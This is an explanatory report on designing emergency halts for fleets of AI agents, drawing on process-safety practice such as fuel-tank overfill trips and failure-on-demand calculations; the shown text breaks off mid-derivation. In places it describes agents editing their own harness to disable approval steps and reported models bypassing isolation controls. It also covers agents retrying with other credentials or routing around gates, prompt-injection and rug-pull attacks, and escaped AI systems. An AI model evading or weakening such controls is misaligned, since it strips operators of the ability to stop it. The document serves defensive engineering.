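# Emergency halts for fleets of AI agents: what process safety teaches

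## What it means to halt a fleet of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as payment systems, databases or web browsers. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent works in a loop, planning a step, acting, reading the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. A fleet is all the agents one organisation runs, often copies of the same model with the same permissions. Halting a fleet means stopping those agents from acting on the outside world, whether or not their processes keep running. An agent that still produces plans but can no longer send a payment or change a record has halted in this sense.

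*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reported that large companies, including Adobe and Salesforce, were already deep into rolling out agents by the autumn of 2026. Proposals for "AI kill switches" appeared in the same months. A bill in the US Congress would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley compared the idea to one big switch that turns off all the machines in a factory, and called the AI version more an aspiration than a reality. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that an AI kill switch would be "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate and safely degrade a system.

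Chemical plants and fuel depots use shutdown layers rather than a single switch. These layers are equipment separate from normal control, used only to bring a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) names these systems as the industrial precedent for the current proposals.

### What an agent is made of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and illustrates them with an employee's expense claim. The model reads photographs of receipts and works out the amounts. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The tools connect the model to the expense software, and without them it could read a receipt but not file it. The environment determines which files and systems the agent can reach.

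The harness, the least familiar of these, is described in United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, split it into eight components. Two of them constrain what an agent does, and either can fail on its own. The sandbox sets the technical boundary around the agent's process, and the permission model determines which actions inside it need approval. An agent in a sound sandbox can still carry out a destructive operation if its permissions are too wide, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox.

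Two further parts, credentials and hosting, matter for halts. Credentials are the digital keys that a payment system checks before it accepts an order. Hosting is the set of computers on which everything runs. These computers often have two owners, because the harness may run on the company's servers while the model runs at an outside provider. Someone could interrupt the loop at any of these parts. But Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the party with technical control over a given stopping point may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

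Telling the agents to stop is the weakest way to halt a fleet. Gertler and colleagues classify written instructions as context for the model rather than rules enforced by software; a check that must always happen needs a control that works whether or not the model complies. A "stop" message sent to every agent may well work on most days, but it is only as reliable as the model's own behaviour, which is likely to have already gone wrong in an emergency.

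### Five thousand agents that pay suppliers and issue refunds

Suppose a company has 5,000 agents. Some read suppliers' invoices, match them to orders and pay them. Others read customers' complaints and issue refunds. All run the same model in the same harness and hold credentials for the same payment system. If each agent completes six payments or refunds an hour, averaging $400 each, the fleet completes 500 transactions a minute, worth $200,000 in total.

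Copies of one model share weaknesses, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas five thousand human clerks would mostly make different ones on different days. If an update to the invoice-reading tool misplaces a decimal point, every agent that uses the tool gets the wrong figure. Gertler and colleagues describe a deliberate version, the rug-pull attack, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but remains trusted. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which hides instructions inside content that the agent has to process. Hidden text in an invoice template that deceives one copy has a good chance of deceiving the rest.

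A fault shared by all the copies may cause errors only some of the time, because models' outputs are partly random and each agent handles different invoices. For example, 3% of payments might go wrong across the whole fleet. This is harder to notice than total failure, and switching off one agent won't fix it because they all have the fault.

### One tank and its shutdown layer

The simplest industrial counterpart is a petrol tank that could overfill. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the 2009 final report of the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group, explains how to protect such a tank. The group worked in the aftermath of a 2005 accident at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, where an overfilled tank released a large cloud of vapour that exploded.

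In normal operation a gauge measures the level, and the operators or a control system end the transfer at a planned height. The shutdown layer stands apart from all that and has three parts:

- a sensor near the top of the tank, which trips at a "high-high" level that the fuel should never reach;
- a logic solver, the device that receives the sensor's signal and decides what to do;
- a valve on the supply pipe, which closes on command and also closes if it loses power.

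Engineers call the valve the final element, the part that does the stopping. The report adds that it must not reopen by itself.

The trip level depends on how fast the tank fills and how long the flow takes to stop. The report's example tank is 20 metres high and holds 10,000 cubic metres, or 500 per metre of height. Fuel arrives at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, or 20 a minute. The report allows two minutes after the trip for the flow to stop completely, including time to close a second valve remotely if the first fails. In that time, 40 cubic metres of fuel can enter, raising the level by 40/500 = 0.08 metres, so the trip must be set at 19.92 metres or lower. The alarm for operators is set at 19.72 metres because the report allows them five minutes to act before the trip.

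The layer gives little protection if it depends on the equipment it backs up. A shutdown system that took its reading from the tank gauge would be useless if the gauge stuck. The COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulator for major-accident sites, therefore asked for a shutdown system physically and electrically separate from the gauge in its draft standard *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008). Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than four decades in process automation, states the general rule that a control function should not be its own last line of protection. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) applies this rule to AI, arguing that it may optimise a process but should have no authority over the process's safeguards.

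Engineers call a safeguard that meets this standard an independent protection layer. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines it as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its harmful end, and that neither the initiating event nor any other layer can impair. Most of the seven attributes the entry lists concern reliability and upkeep, but two, access security and management of change, seem especially relevant to software.

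A demand is an occasion on which the shutdown layer has to act. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter from the reliability engineer Marvin Rausand's textbook, describes "low-demand" systems as those that face a demand no more than once a year. The characteristic weakness of such systems is that faults can stay hidden while they sit idle between demands. A valve that has seized open, for example, looks exactly like a healthy open valve. This is a dangerous undetected failure, meaning a fault that would prevent the shutdown and that nobody notices until a test or a demand. A spurious trip occurs when the valve closes though there was no danger. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, lists the two main functions of a shutdown system as acting when a real demand comes and avoiding spurious trips. The safe state is the condition the shutdown must reach, such as no flow into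 the tank, and the plant's designers define it in advance.

Two standards govern most of this work. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. According to a basic guide from the IEC (2004), it requires separate statements of what each safety function does and how likely it is to succeed. In the guide's example, a machine has a spinning blade under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the motor must cut out and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The function must also meet level 2 on a four-step scale of reliability, the safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61511 adapts the general standard to the process industries and, according to the IEC (2016), covers a shutdown system from specification to maintenance.

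Neither standard was written for agent fleets. IEC 61508 defines harm as injury and damage to health, although the 2004 guide allows the standard to be used for systems that protect equipment or products. Voting on the first part of a third edition ended on 13 November 2026. The IEC (2026) lists clarifications about AI in the scope, with the related requirements confined to hazard and risk analysis. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

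### From the tank to the fleet

Each part of the tank's protection has a counterpart in the payments company.

| Role | Tank | Fleet | Example of a dangerous failure in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | High-high level sensor | Monitor that watches payments | The monitor loses its data feed and shows no errors |
| Decision | Logic solver | Fixed rule, or a person on call | The person on call is asleep |
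| Signal | Wiring to the valve | Stop command | The command misses agents on a second cloud provider |
| Final element | Valve | Gate that every payment must pass | The gate keeps accepting a credential it should refuse |

In the fleet, the harness, its permissions and the staff who approve unusual payments provide normal control, as the gauge and the operators do. The separation rule therefore means that the monitor should take its figures from the bank or the payment system, because the agents' own logs may contain the error it has to catch, and that the gate should sit outside the harness, in front of the payment system. If the gate refuses payments whenever it loses contact with the monitor, it works like a fail-closed valve, but each network drop then causes a false halt, the fleet's equivalent of a spurious trip.

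The tank calculation also applies to a fleet of agents. If a halt takes two minutes, the fleet makes another 1,000 payments in that time, worth $400,000. A company that can bear at most $1 million in wrong payments, and assumes that every payment is wrong in the worst case, has to start the halt before losses pass $600,000. A five-minute halt leaves no margin, because the fleet pays out $1 million in that time.

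British guidance changed between 2008 and 2009 on whether a person should fill the decision role. The 2008 draft called for fully automatic overfill protection to rule out a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. The concern was human error, since an operator who misreads the level during filling can't be relied on to notice the mistake a few minutes later. The 2009 report preferred automatic systems but accepted alternatives that include an operator if the site could show equivalent protection, though it said such a system was unlikely to rate above SIL 1, the lowest level. IEC 61508 counts any critical action of a human operator as part of the safety system. By that standard, a manager who must approve a fleet-wide halt is a component of the halt system and has a failure rate, as the other components do.

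The fleet is more like a tank farm than a single tank. The 2009 report includes a layout in which one valve serves several tanks and any tank's sensor can close it. A shared payment gate works the same way and has the same weakness. If it fails to close, all 5,000 agents carry on. Sending each agent a separate stop command avoids that weakness, but some agents may keep running. Halt completeness is the share of the fleet that has stopped acting after the order. Even at 98%, 100 agents are still working and moving $4,000 a minute.

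### Where the comparison strains

Much of shutdown engineering relies on statistics about wear. Valves corrode and springs weaken, and records from many similar valves give a usable estimate of how often one will fail. Software doesn't wear out this way. Rausand separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design error and disappear only when someone changes the design, the procedure or the documentation. A gate that mishandles a new type of credential will do so every time and on every server, and a second gate running the same code adds no protection against that error. Plants have systematic failures too, and IEC 61508 addresses them with qualitative requirements on design and testing. But they make up a larger share of failures in a fleet, where nearly everything from the monitor to the gate is software. The fleet's owners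 may also change that software every week, so a failure rate measured last year might describe a system that no longer exists.

Unlike petrol, which cannot change the settings of a tank's level sensor, an agent can sometimes change its own controls. Gertler and colleagues note that leading coding agents now write parts of their own harness. They sketch a sequence of steps, none alarming alone, in which an agent loosens a test, gives a new tool write access and then disables the approval step that governed the tool. OpenAI has reported that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal security evaluations in July 2026. A halt can also fail in less dramatic ways. An agent whose payment the gate refuses may treat the refusal as one more obstacle and try a different credential. Outside attackers may also want the halt to fail. The standards offer limited help here. The 2004 guide puts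 protection against unauthorised interference outside the scope of IEC 61508, and the new edition sets requirements on malevolent action only within the analysis of hazards and risks. Koelemij would bar AI systems from changing shutdown logic, altering trip settings or bypassing safeguards. In a chemical plant this would restrict a new technology, but a company whose agents also maintain its software might have to take away work they already do.

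The last difficulty is deciding what state is safe. Anyone can check whether fuel has stopped flowing into a tank, but a stopped fleet may have left an agent between two steps, with a refund sent but not yet recorded. Another agent that finds no record of the refund may pay it again. Stopping a process plant can also create a hazard. Closing a valve against moving fuel can send a pressure surge back along the pipe. The COMAH Competent Authority therefore proposed to exempt existing sites from automatic shutdown where surge would be the more serious danger, until practical solutions existed. Rausand notes that a process may pass through several intermediate safe states, and that some conditions stay safe only under continuous control. A plant's designers can usually decide what state is safe once for each piece of equipment, but the payments company has to decide for each kind of task, and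 the answers can conflict. For example, a closed gate prevents a second payment to one customer but delays a refund that the company owes another by Friday.

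## How a stop order reaches thousands of agents

To halt its 5,000 agents, the payments company has to get the order to the agents or to something they all depend on. It can send a stop message for each agent's software to carry out, close a gate between the agents and their tools or models, revoke the agents' credentials, let short-lived permissions expire, or cut off the network, computers or power.

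| Method | Who controls it | How long it takes | Agents it misses | If the method itself breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop message | The team that runs the harness | Until each agent's next check | Agents that never receive or check the message | Agents usually carry on |
| Gate | Whoever runs the gateway, the payment system or the model | Until the next request | Agents with another route | All requests fail, or all pass, depending on the fault |
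| Revoked credentials | The team that issues them | Seconds, or until existing credentials expire | Unregistered agents and agents with other keys | Agents keep their access |
| Expiring permissions | Whoever runs the renewal service | At most one lifetime | Agents with long-lived keys | An outage halts the fleet; a service that won't stop renewing keeps it going |
| Network, compute or power | The company, its cloud provider or the data centre | Minutes at best | Copies hosted elsewhere | Agents carry on |

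### Stop messages

In the simplest version, the harness reads a flag before every action and exits if someone has set it. Hemingway (2026) built this in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* around a mock agent that would otherwise have called a paid tool five times a second forever. The flag sits outside the agent's process, where the agent can read it but not change it. This is more reliable than asking the model to stop because ordinary code checks the flag, but every harness in the fleet has to run that code.

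The halt takes as long as the gap between checks of the stop flag. If the harness checks only between tasks, every agent will finish the payment or refund it is working on, and the fleet will send another 5,000 transactions, worth $2 million, in the ten minutes after the order. If the harness checks immediately before each payment, almost none will go out.

Ordinary business software has long worked this way. Workato sells a connector that links a company's own servers to its online applications, and calls it an agent although it involves no AI. According to Workato's *Stop an on-prem agent*, the connector has 30 seconds by default to finish pending requests after it receives a termination signal, and then shuts itself down. Workato recommends disabling the connector before stopping it, so that no new work arrives during the shutdown. For the payments fleet, a 30-second grace period would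 allow 250 more transactions, totaling $100,000.

Some agents get stuck and don't respond. A post on the community site of ServiceNow, a business-software company, lists manual steps for stopping them. An administrator first tries the Cancel option in the menu. If that fails, the administrator terminates the underlying job, and if the task still shows as in progress, cancels it in a database table. The administrator also has to switch off the agent's trigger, the event that starts it, or the agent may start again. These steps are manageable for one agent, but a company with 5,000 would need to script them in advance.

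The flag can also fail without anyone noticing. In Hemingway's first example, a missing value counts as permission to continue, so an agent that cannot find its flag keeps working. For real use, the post recommends that agents stop when the control is unavailable. The example also limits the agent to 50 steps, which ends the loop even if no stop order arrives.

### Gates that refuse calls

A gate can stop an agent without its cooperation by blocking access to something the agent needs. The company can put one in front of the tools, the model or both. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, and several companies sell gateways for that traffic. MintMCP's gateway has a single switch that rejects every tool call routed through it. According to MintMCP, sessions already under way fail on their next request, while administrators can still log in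 and reverse the switch.

A gate in front of the model works less directly. An agent can't choose a next step without its model, but a payment order it has already sent will still go through, and a harness may switch to a backup model at another provider. The gate in front of the payment system therefore matters most for the payments company.

MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business applications, sells a gate that controls agents' access to models. The company claims in its marketing that the product blocks a quarantined agent simultaneously across every model proxy (a checkpoint that passes requests on to a model). But according to its instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and an administrator has to apply the blocking policy to each proxy separately. Any proxy the administrator missed would let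 a quarantined agent through.

Several other settings in the same instructions could leave the gate open while it appears to be in service:

- The gate compares agents' identifiers character by character, so a typing error in the block list blocks nobody.
- The detection policy and the blocking policy must read the agent's identity from the same field, or the identity that one flags will not be the identity that the other blocks.
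- A detection policy with no rules forwards every request and detects nothing.
- After one alert, the system waits an hour by default before it repeats the same alert about the same agent. Someone who misses the first may not see another until then.

These are all dangerous undetected failures, and a test on a harmless agent would reveal most of them. MuleSoft advises customers to practise a stop and a restore before they need one. Its system quarantines nothing until a person has reviewed and confirmed it. If that took ten seconds per agent, one person would need almost 14 hours to get through the fleet. An administrator can instead paste in a list of identifiers or, according to the marketing material, stop a whole tenant (roughly, one customer's share of the system) in a single action.

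A gate cannot stop agents that have another route. One agent may still hold a direct key to the payment system from testing, and another may run on an employee's laptop and never have used the gateway. An agent might also look for a way around the gate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. A gate run by the payment system itself is harder to avoid, because there is no other way to pay.

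### Revoking credentials

The company can leave the route open and take away the agents' right to use it. An agent usually proves its identity with a token, a digitally signed pass that an identity service issues after checking who is asking. Okta, which sells such a service, describes its kill switch for agents as a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the server that issues the tokens, after which the agent can't obtain new ones. Okta says it plans to have bad behaviour by an agent trigger the procedure automatically. For now, it says, customers who need a near-real-time response must set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for staff.

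Tokens the agent already holds stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator explicitly revokes them. Even explicit revocation may not take effect immediately. Many tokens are stateless, so the payment system can check the signature and expiry date without contacting the service that issued the token. This makes checking fast, but a payment system that never contacts the issuer will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, documentation for another identity product, warns that suspending an agent leaves its existing tokens valid, and advises short token lifetimes for that reason.

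With tokens that last an hour, the payments fleet could make up to 30,000 more transactions, worth $12 million, after the company stopped issuing tokens. If the expiry times were spread evenly over the hour, the total would be about half that. The payment system could check every token with the issuer before accepting it, which would cut the delay to seconds. But then an outage at the issuer would stop payments too, unless the payment system accepted unchecked tokens during outages, in which case revoked tokens would still work until the issuer recovered.

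Revocation also depends on an accurate list of agents, because an administrator can't disable a record that doesn't exist. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* claims that teams frequently deploy agents without registering them with their company's identity service. The problem is plausible, but Okta sells the remedy, so its claim about frequency deserves some caution.

### De-energise to trip

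Stop messages, block lists and revocation work only if someone sends an instruction and it arrives. If the network between the control room and the fleet goes down, the agents keep working and no one can stop them.

Process engineers avoid this with valves like the petrol tank's, which need continuous power to stay open. Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, describes a common version. While the pressure in a vessel is below its limit, a switch stays closed and current flows to a solenoid, a small electrically operated valve, which lets compressed air push the main shutdown valve open. When the pressure passes the limit, the switch opens and the current stops. The compressed air no longer holds the main valve open, and a spring closes it.

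Engineers call this design de-energise to trip. A cut cable stops the system just as a shutdown signal would. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* lists loss of power, cable failure, controller failure and an interrupted signal as faults that send such a system to its safe state. The opposite design, energise to trip, needs power to act, so a flat battery can disable it while everything looks normal.

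A system that trips when it loses power has more spurious trips, because any loose wire stops the plant. In *Energise to trip*, Foord and Howard compare the availability as well as the safety of this design with one that needs power to trip. They found very little specific guidance on choosing between the two, typically a paragraph or two that concentrated on being fail-safe, and wondered whether engineers took the fail-safe principle for granted.

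The design doesn't protect against every fault. If a valve has seized open, the spring can't close it when the power fails.

### Permissions that run out

Expiring permissions let a company halt a fleet of agents without sending a message to any of them. Each agent holds a permission that lasts, say, five minutes, and a renewal service replaces it for as long as the company wants the agent to work. If the company stops renewing, every agent without another credential loses access when its permission expires, even if it is stuck, disobedient or forgotten.

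If each permission lasts five minutes, the last one the service issued before the halt will expire within five minutes of the halt. After that, no agent can start a new authorised action. Payments the bank has already accepted will still go through, and some tasks will be left half done.

The amount the fleet pays out in those five minutes depends on when the agents last renewed their permissions. If each agent renews at the last moment and renewals are spread evenly over time, permissions have an average of two and a half minutes left when the halt begins. The fleet then makes 500 × 2.5 = 1,250 more transactions, worth $500,000. If every agent had renewed just before the halt, as might happen shortly after a restart, the fleet would pay out $1 million.

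If agents renew their permissions just before they expire, even a brief outage stops any agent whose permission expires during it. The company could have its agents start trying to renew when two minutes remain. An outage shorter than two minutes would then stop no one, a three-minute outage would stop about a third of the fleet, and an outage of five minutes or more would stop every agent. But permissions would have an average of three and a half minutes left at the start of a real halt, which raises the expected payout to $700,000. Giving permissions a longer lifetime makes outages less disruptive but halts slower.

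The agents must not be able to renew their own permissions without the service's approval. The payment gate has to check the expiry time on every payment, because if it checks only when a session opens, the session can continue indefinitely. The gate also needs a correct clock. If the clock is four minutes slow, the gate will accept each permission for four minutes too long.

A renewal service that keeps renewing permissions after the stop order is the equivalent of a seized valve. This might happen if the company runs two renewal servers for reliability and the order reaches only one. Expiring permissions therefore eliminate the dangerous failures caused by lost contact, but not those in which something keeps granting permission. They also make the whole fleet depend on one more shared service.

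Like the tank's valve, the renewal service must not reopen by itself. An engineering standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory includes in its definition of fail-safe that a system must remain in the safe state once it gets there. A renewal service that restarts after an outage should keep refusing renewals until someone decides the fleet may resume.

### Cutting the network, the computers or the power

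The company can also stop the machines that the agents run on. If it manages its own servers, its engineers can close the network connections or end the processes within minutes. In a rented cloud, they have to use the provider's controls, and they must first switch off any feature that automatically replaces stopped agents.

These measures work on agents that ignore messages and hold valid credentials, but they are hard to target precisely. They also stop healthy agents on the same servers, and may stop the monitoring and logging that staff need to find out what happened. Agents at a second cloud provider keep running. If an outside provider owns the chips that run the company's model, the company can't switch them off, and the provider would be reluctant to cut off other customers who share them.

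Most writing about this level concerns governments rather than companies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) surveyed what a state would need for a national or worldwide halt in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They saw no technological hurdle to controls at data centres, including kill switches for chips and limits on the connections between chips. They gave their lowest readiness rating to restrictions built into the chips themselves.

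Technical readiness doesn't guarantee a fast halt. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials have no quick, lawful way to cut the power to an escaped AI system. Someone would first have to find out where the system was running. On-site backup power could then keep it going, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. The paper calls cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". Data centres are built to keep running through a power failure, unlike a safety valve that closes when it loses power.

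### Narrow and broad halts

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), group kill switches by "intervention level", from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications an AI system acts through. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown there. For the payments company, the owners might be a data-centre operator for power, a cloud provider for servers, its own network team for connections, a model provider for the model and a bank for the payments.

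A halt at any level can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues give the examples of blocking one network address or disconnecting many, and of disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. A broader halt is likely to disrupt more unrelated work. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone about to order a halt should find out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Most of this can be prepared in advance, which saves time because looking up the bank's emergency number during the incident could easily take longer than the halt.

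How broad the response should be also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that if an outsider is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's network address or access to the model may be enough. An agent that has escaped its contained environment without the operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination between those responsible for them.

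The payments company would rarely want to stop a single agent, since its agents share their faults. Suppose that 3,000 agents pay invoices, 2,000 issue refunds, and the invoice-reading tool seems to be at fault. If it is, stopping all invoice payments ends the harm and lets customers keep receiving their refunds. But if the fault is in the model that both groups use, the refund agents will continue to send out $80,000 a minute, or $800,000 if staff take ten minutes to realise their mistake. A narrow halt depends on a correct diagnosis, and diagnoses made in the first minutes of an incident are often poor. It therefore seems safer to start with a broad halt and release groups of agents as staff clear them, unless stopping the work would itself do serious harm.

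MuleSoft lets operators stop a single request, a session, one agent or a tenant. None of these neatly matches "every agent that uses the invoice-reading tool". A company that wants such a halt would need to group its agents by tool or type of work beforehand and give each group its own credentials or gate.

### What the makers promise, and what users can find

ServiceNow publicly demonstrated its kill switch at a conference in Las Vegas in May 2026. In a simulated attack, hidden instructions told a pricing agent to set the shipping price to $1 and keep no record of the change. According to The Letter Two (2026), the presenter then used the switch to disable the agent's access to its model and tools through ServiceNow's gateway. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* that the company described the switch as a way to stop any agent anywhere in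 the enterprise in a single action. In a press release, ServiceNow (2026) also claimed that the product could detect an agent exceeding its permissions and shut it down in real time.

None of this was generally available yet, so the manual steps on ServiceNow's community site were a stopgap for customers who had seen the demonstration and did not want to wait. The version that followed covers less than "any agent, anywhere". ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* list agents on two Amazon services, agents on Google's Vertex AI with "limited support", and ServiceNow's own agents. The product can also revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta. The release notes list connectors that find AI systems from other suppliers, including Microsoft and Anthropic, so the dashboard may show agents that the switch can't stop.

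The name "kill switch" is a poor guide to what a feature does. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a second ServiceNow feature, which looks for triggers that repeatedly start an agent on the same records and run up costs. It checks once a day and by default only sends warning emails. If a customer turns on enforcement, it disables a trigger after three consecutive days of excess. This might well save money, but it would be useless in an emergency that lasts minutes.

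*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. Four others ran autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so some of the four may have a stop function they could not find, and some of the 20 may have one that works badly.

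The figure of 20 is little help in judging fleets, because a button that lets one user stop one task counts towards it. Business products come closer to what a fleet's owner needs, but Staufer and colleagues found that some offer only a choice between stopping every agent and withdrawing the deployment.

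## Calculating the chance that a halt fails

Engineers measure the reliability of a plant's shutdown layer by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the layer fails when the plant needs it. The payments company can use the same calculation for a first estimate of the chance that its own halt fails, although some of the assumptions suit valves much better than software.

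### One path, tested at intervals

Suppose the company relies on one path, a stop command that closes the payment gate. A dangerous undetected failure, such as an expired certificate or a changed setting, would keep the gate from closing. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of these failures per year, and τ (tau) the time between proof tests, in years. Assume for now that each test finds any failure present and that staff fix it at once.

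A fault can arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With λ faults a year, each lasting τ/2, the gate spends a fraction λτ/2 of its time unable to close. An emergency that comes at a random moment has the same chance of meeting a broken gate:

PFD ≈ λτ/2

Lundteigen and Rausand derive this more formally in their lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. If faults arise at a constant rate λ, the chance that one has appeared by time t after the last test is 1 − e^(−λt). This is close to λt when λt is small, and the average of λt between 0 and τ is λτ/2.

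Agent fleets have no established failure rates, so this example assumes λ = 0.1 a year, or one hidden fault every ten years, as an illustration. That is close to 0.088 a year (one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours), the lowest rate that Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, lets a plant claim for a control system not built to the safety standards.

With yearly tests, the PFD is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, so the gate would fail to close in one emergency in 20. With monthly tests, it is 0.1 × (1/12)/2, about 0.004, or one in 240. Faults arise just as often with monthly tests but don't last as long. The formula also implies that a fault found in a yearly test has, on average, been there for six months.

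IEC 61508 sorts low-demand systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a band of probability of failure on demand (PFD). *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) reproduces the bands. Because PFD is also the share of time a system spends broken, each band can be converted into hours or days broken per year.

| Level | PFD | Time per year without protection |
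|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 4 to 37 days |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 9 hours to 4 days |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 53 minutes to 9 hours |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 5 to 53 minutes |

The gate's calculated chance of failure falls in the SIL 1 band with yearly tests and the SIL 2 band with monthly tests. To qualify for either level, the gate must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and build the system.

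The formula works only if emergencies are much rarer than tests. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. A company that expects one serious emergency a year can't rely on a yearly drill, because the emergency is about as likely as the drill to reveal the fault first. Monthly tests would satisfy the rule for this company.

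The halt is also unavailable while the gate is being repaired. If the agents keep paying suppliers during a week-long repair, that adds about 0.1 × 7/365 = 0.002 to the PFD, almost half as much as hidden faults contribute with monthly tests. Lundteigen and Rausand note that this term disappears if the process stays in a safe state during the repair. For the payments company, that would mean no automatic payments until the gate works again.

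### Tests that miss some faults

Few tests find everything. According to Valve Magazine (2017), a test that only confirms that a valve can travel its full distance typically has an effectiveness of about 70%, and perhaps much less if the valve also has to shut tightly. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, handle this by splitting the failure rate in two. Faults that the test can reveal last for half a test interval on average. The rest stay hidden until a full overhaul, or until an emergency. If c is the share of faults that the test reveals and T is the time between overhauls, then

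PFD ≈ cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

Suppose the payments company's monthly drill reveals 70% of faults, and only a thorough review every three years reveals the other 30%. The first term is 0.7 × 0.1 × (1/12)/2 = 0.003. The second is 0.3 × 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.045. The total is 0.048, about the same as for one perfect test a year, and over 90% of it comes from faults that the drill can't reveal.

Drilling every day would only lower the figure to 0.045. Raising the drill's coverage to 90% would lower it to 0.019, and holding the thorough review every year would lower it to 0.018. HSE makes the same point with a valve that gets a full test only every four years, when the plant shuts down. Its PFD is 0.032 without partial tests and 0.015 with one every three months, but even hourly partial tests could not lower it below 0.014.

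Coverage therefore matters more than frequency once drills are fairly frequent, and drills miss faults mostly because they differ from real emergencies. Rausand and Lundteigen write that engineers who call a test perfect assume that its conditions match those of a real demand, that it reveals every dangerous fault and introduces none, and that repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes realistic enough.

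A drill in a test environment, a separate copy of the system with no real money in it, departs a long way from the first assumption. It can show that the stop command is correctly written and that the gate's code refuses a payment when told to. It can't show whether:

- the live gate has the same settings as the copy;
- some live agents hold a direct key to the payment system;
- the administrator on duty has permission to close the live gate;
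- the identity service can revoke thousands of credentials at once.

The last of these depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose the identity service accepts 100 revocations a minute. A drill with 50 agents finishes in 30 seconds and raises no concern, but revoking the credentials of all 5,000 takes 50 minutes, by which time the fleet could have paid out around $5 million.

HSE asks for tests under the conditions expected at the trip, and for end-to-end tests at appropriate intervals. Where a plant can't safely test under those conditions, it should explain how it will find the faults that only such tests would reveal. E2G's *Engineering 101*, an introduction to plant safety systems from an engineering firm, warns that checking a sensor's accuracy doesn't establish that the whole loop will act, because the fault may lie in the wiring or an output relay. A company that uses a dashboard to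 confirm that its payment monitor is receiving data has checked only the sensor.

Plants often compromise with a partial stroke test, which moves a shutdown valve perhaps 15% of the way towards closed, enough to show that it hasn't seized without disturbing production. The payments company could similarly halt 50 randomly chosen live agents every week. This would test the real gate, credentials and staff with little disruption. It wouldn't test for overload, so the company would still sometimes have to stop the whole live fleet.

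Tests can also make a halt more likely to fail. Someone who bypasses the gate to keep a drill from interrupting customers' refunds may forget to remove the bypass. E2G counts safety functions left in bypass indefinitely among the most common and most preventable deficiencies that safety audits find.

### A second way to stop

The company could add a second path, such as revoking all the agents' credentials, so that either path alone can stop the payments. This should make a failed halt much less likely, though it also adds a second source of false halts.

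If the two paths fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t after a test is about (λt)². The average over the interval is (λτ)²/3, or 0.0033 with yearly tests. Squaring the single path's 0.05 gives 0.0025, which is too low because the paths are tested on the same date, so both are most likely to be broken just before the next test.

Real paths also share causes of failure. The usual way to allow for this is the beta factor (β), the estimated share of a component's failures that would disable its duplicate as well. Lundteigen and Rausand treat these shared failures as one extra component in the chain, which fails at the rate βλ and has no backup:

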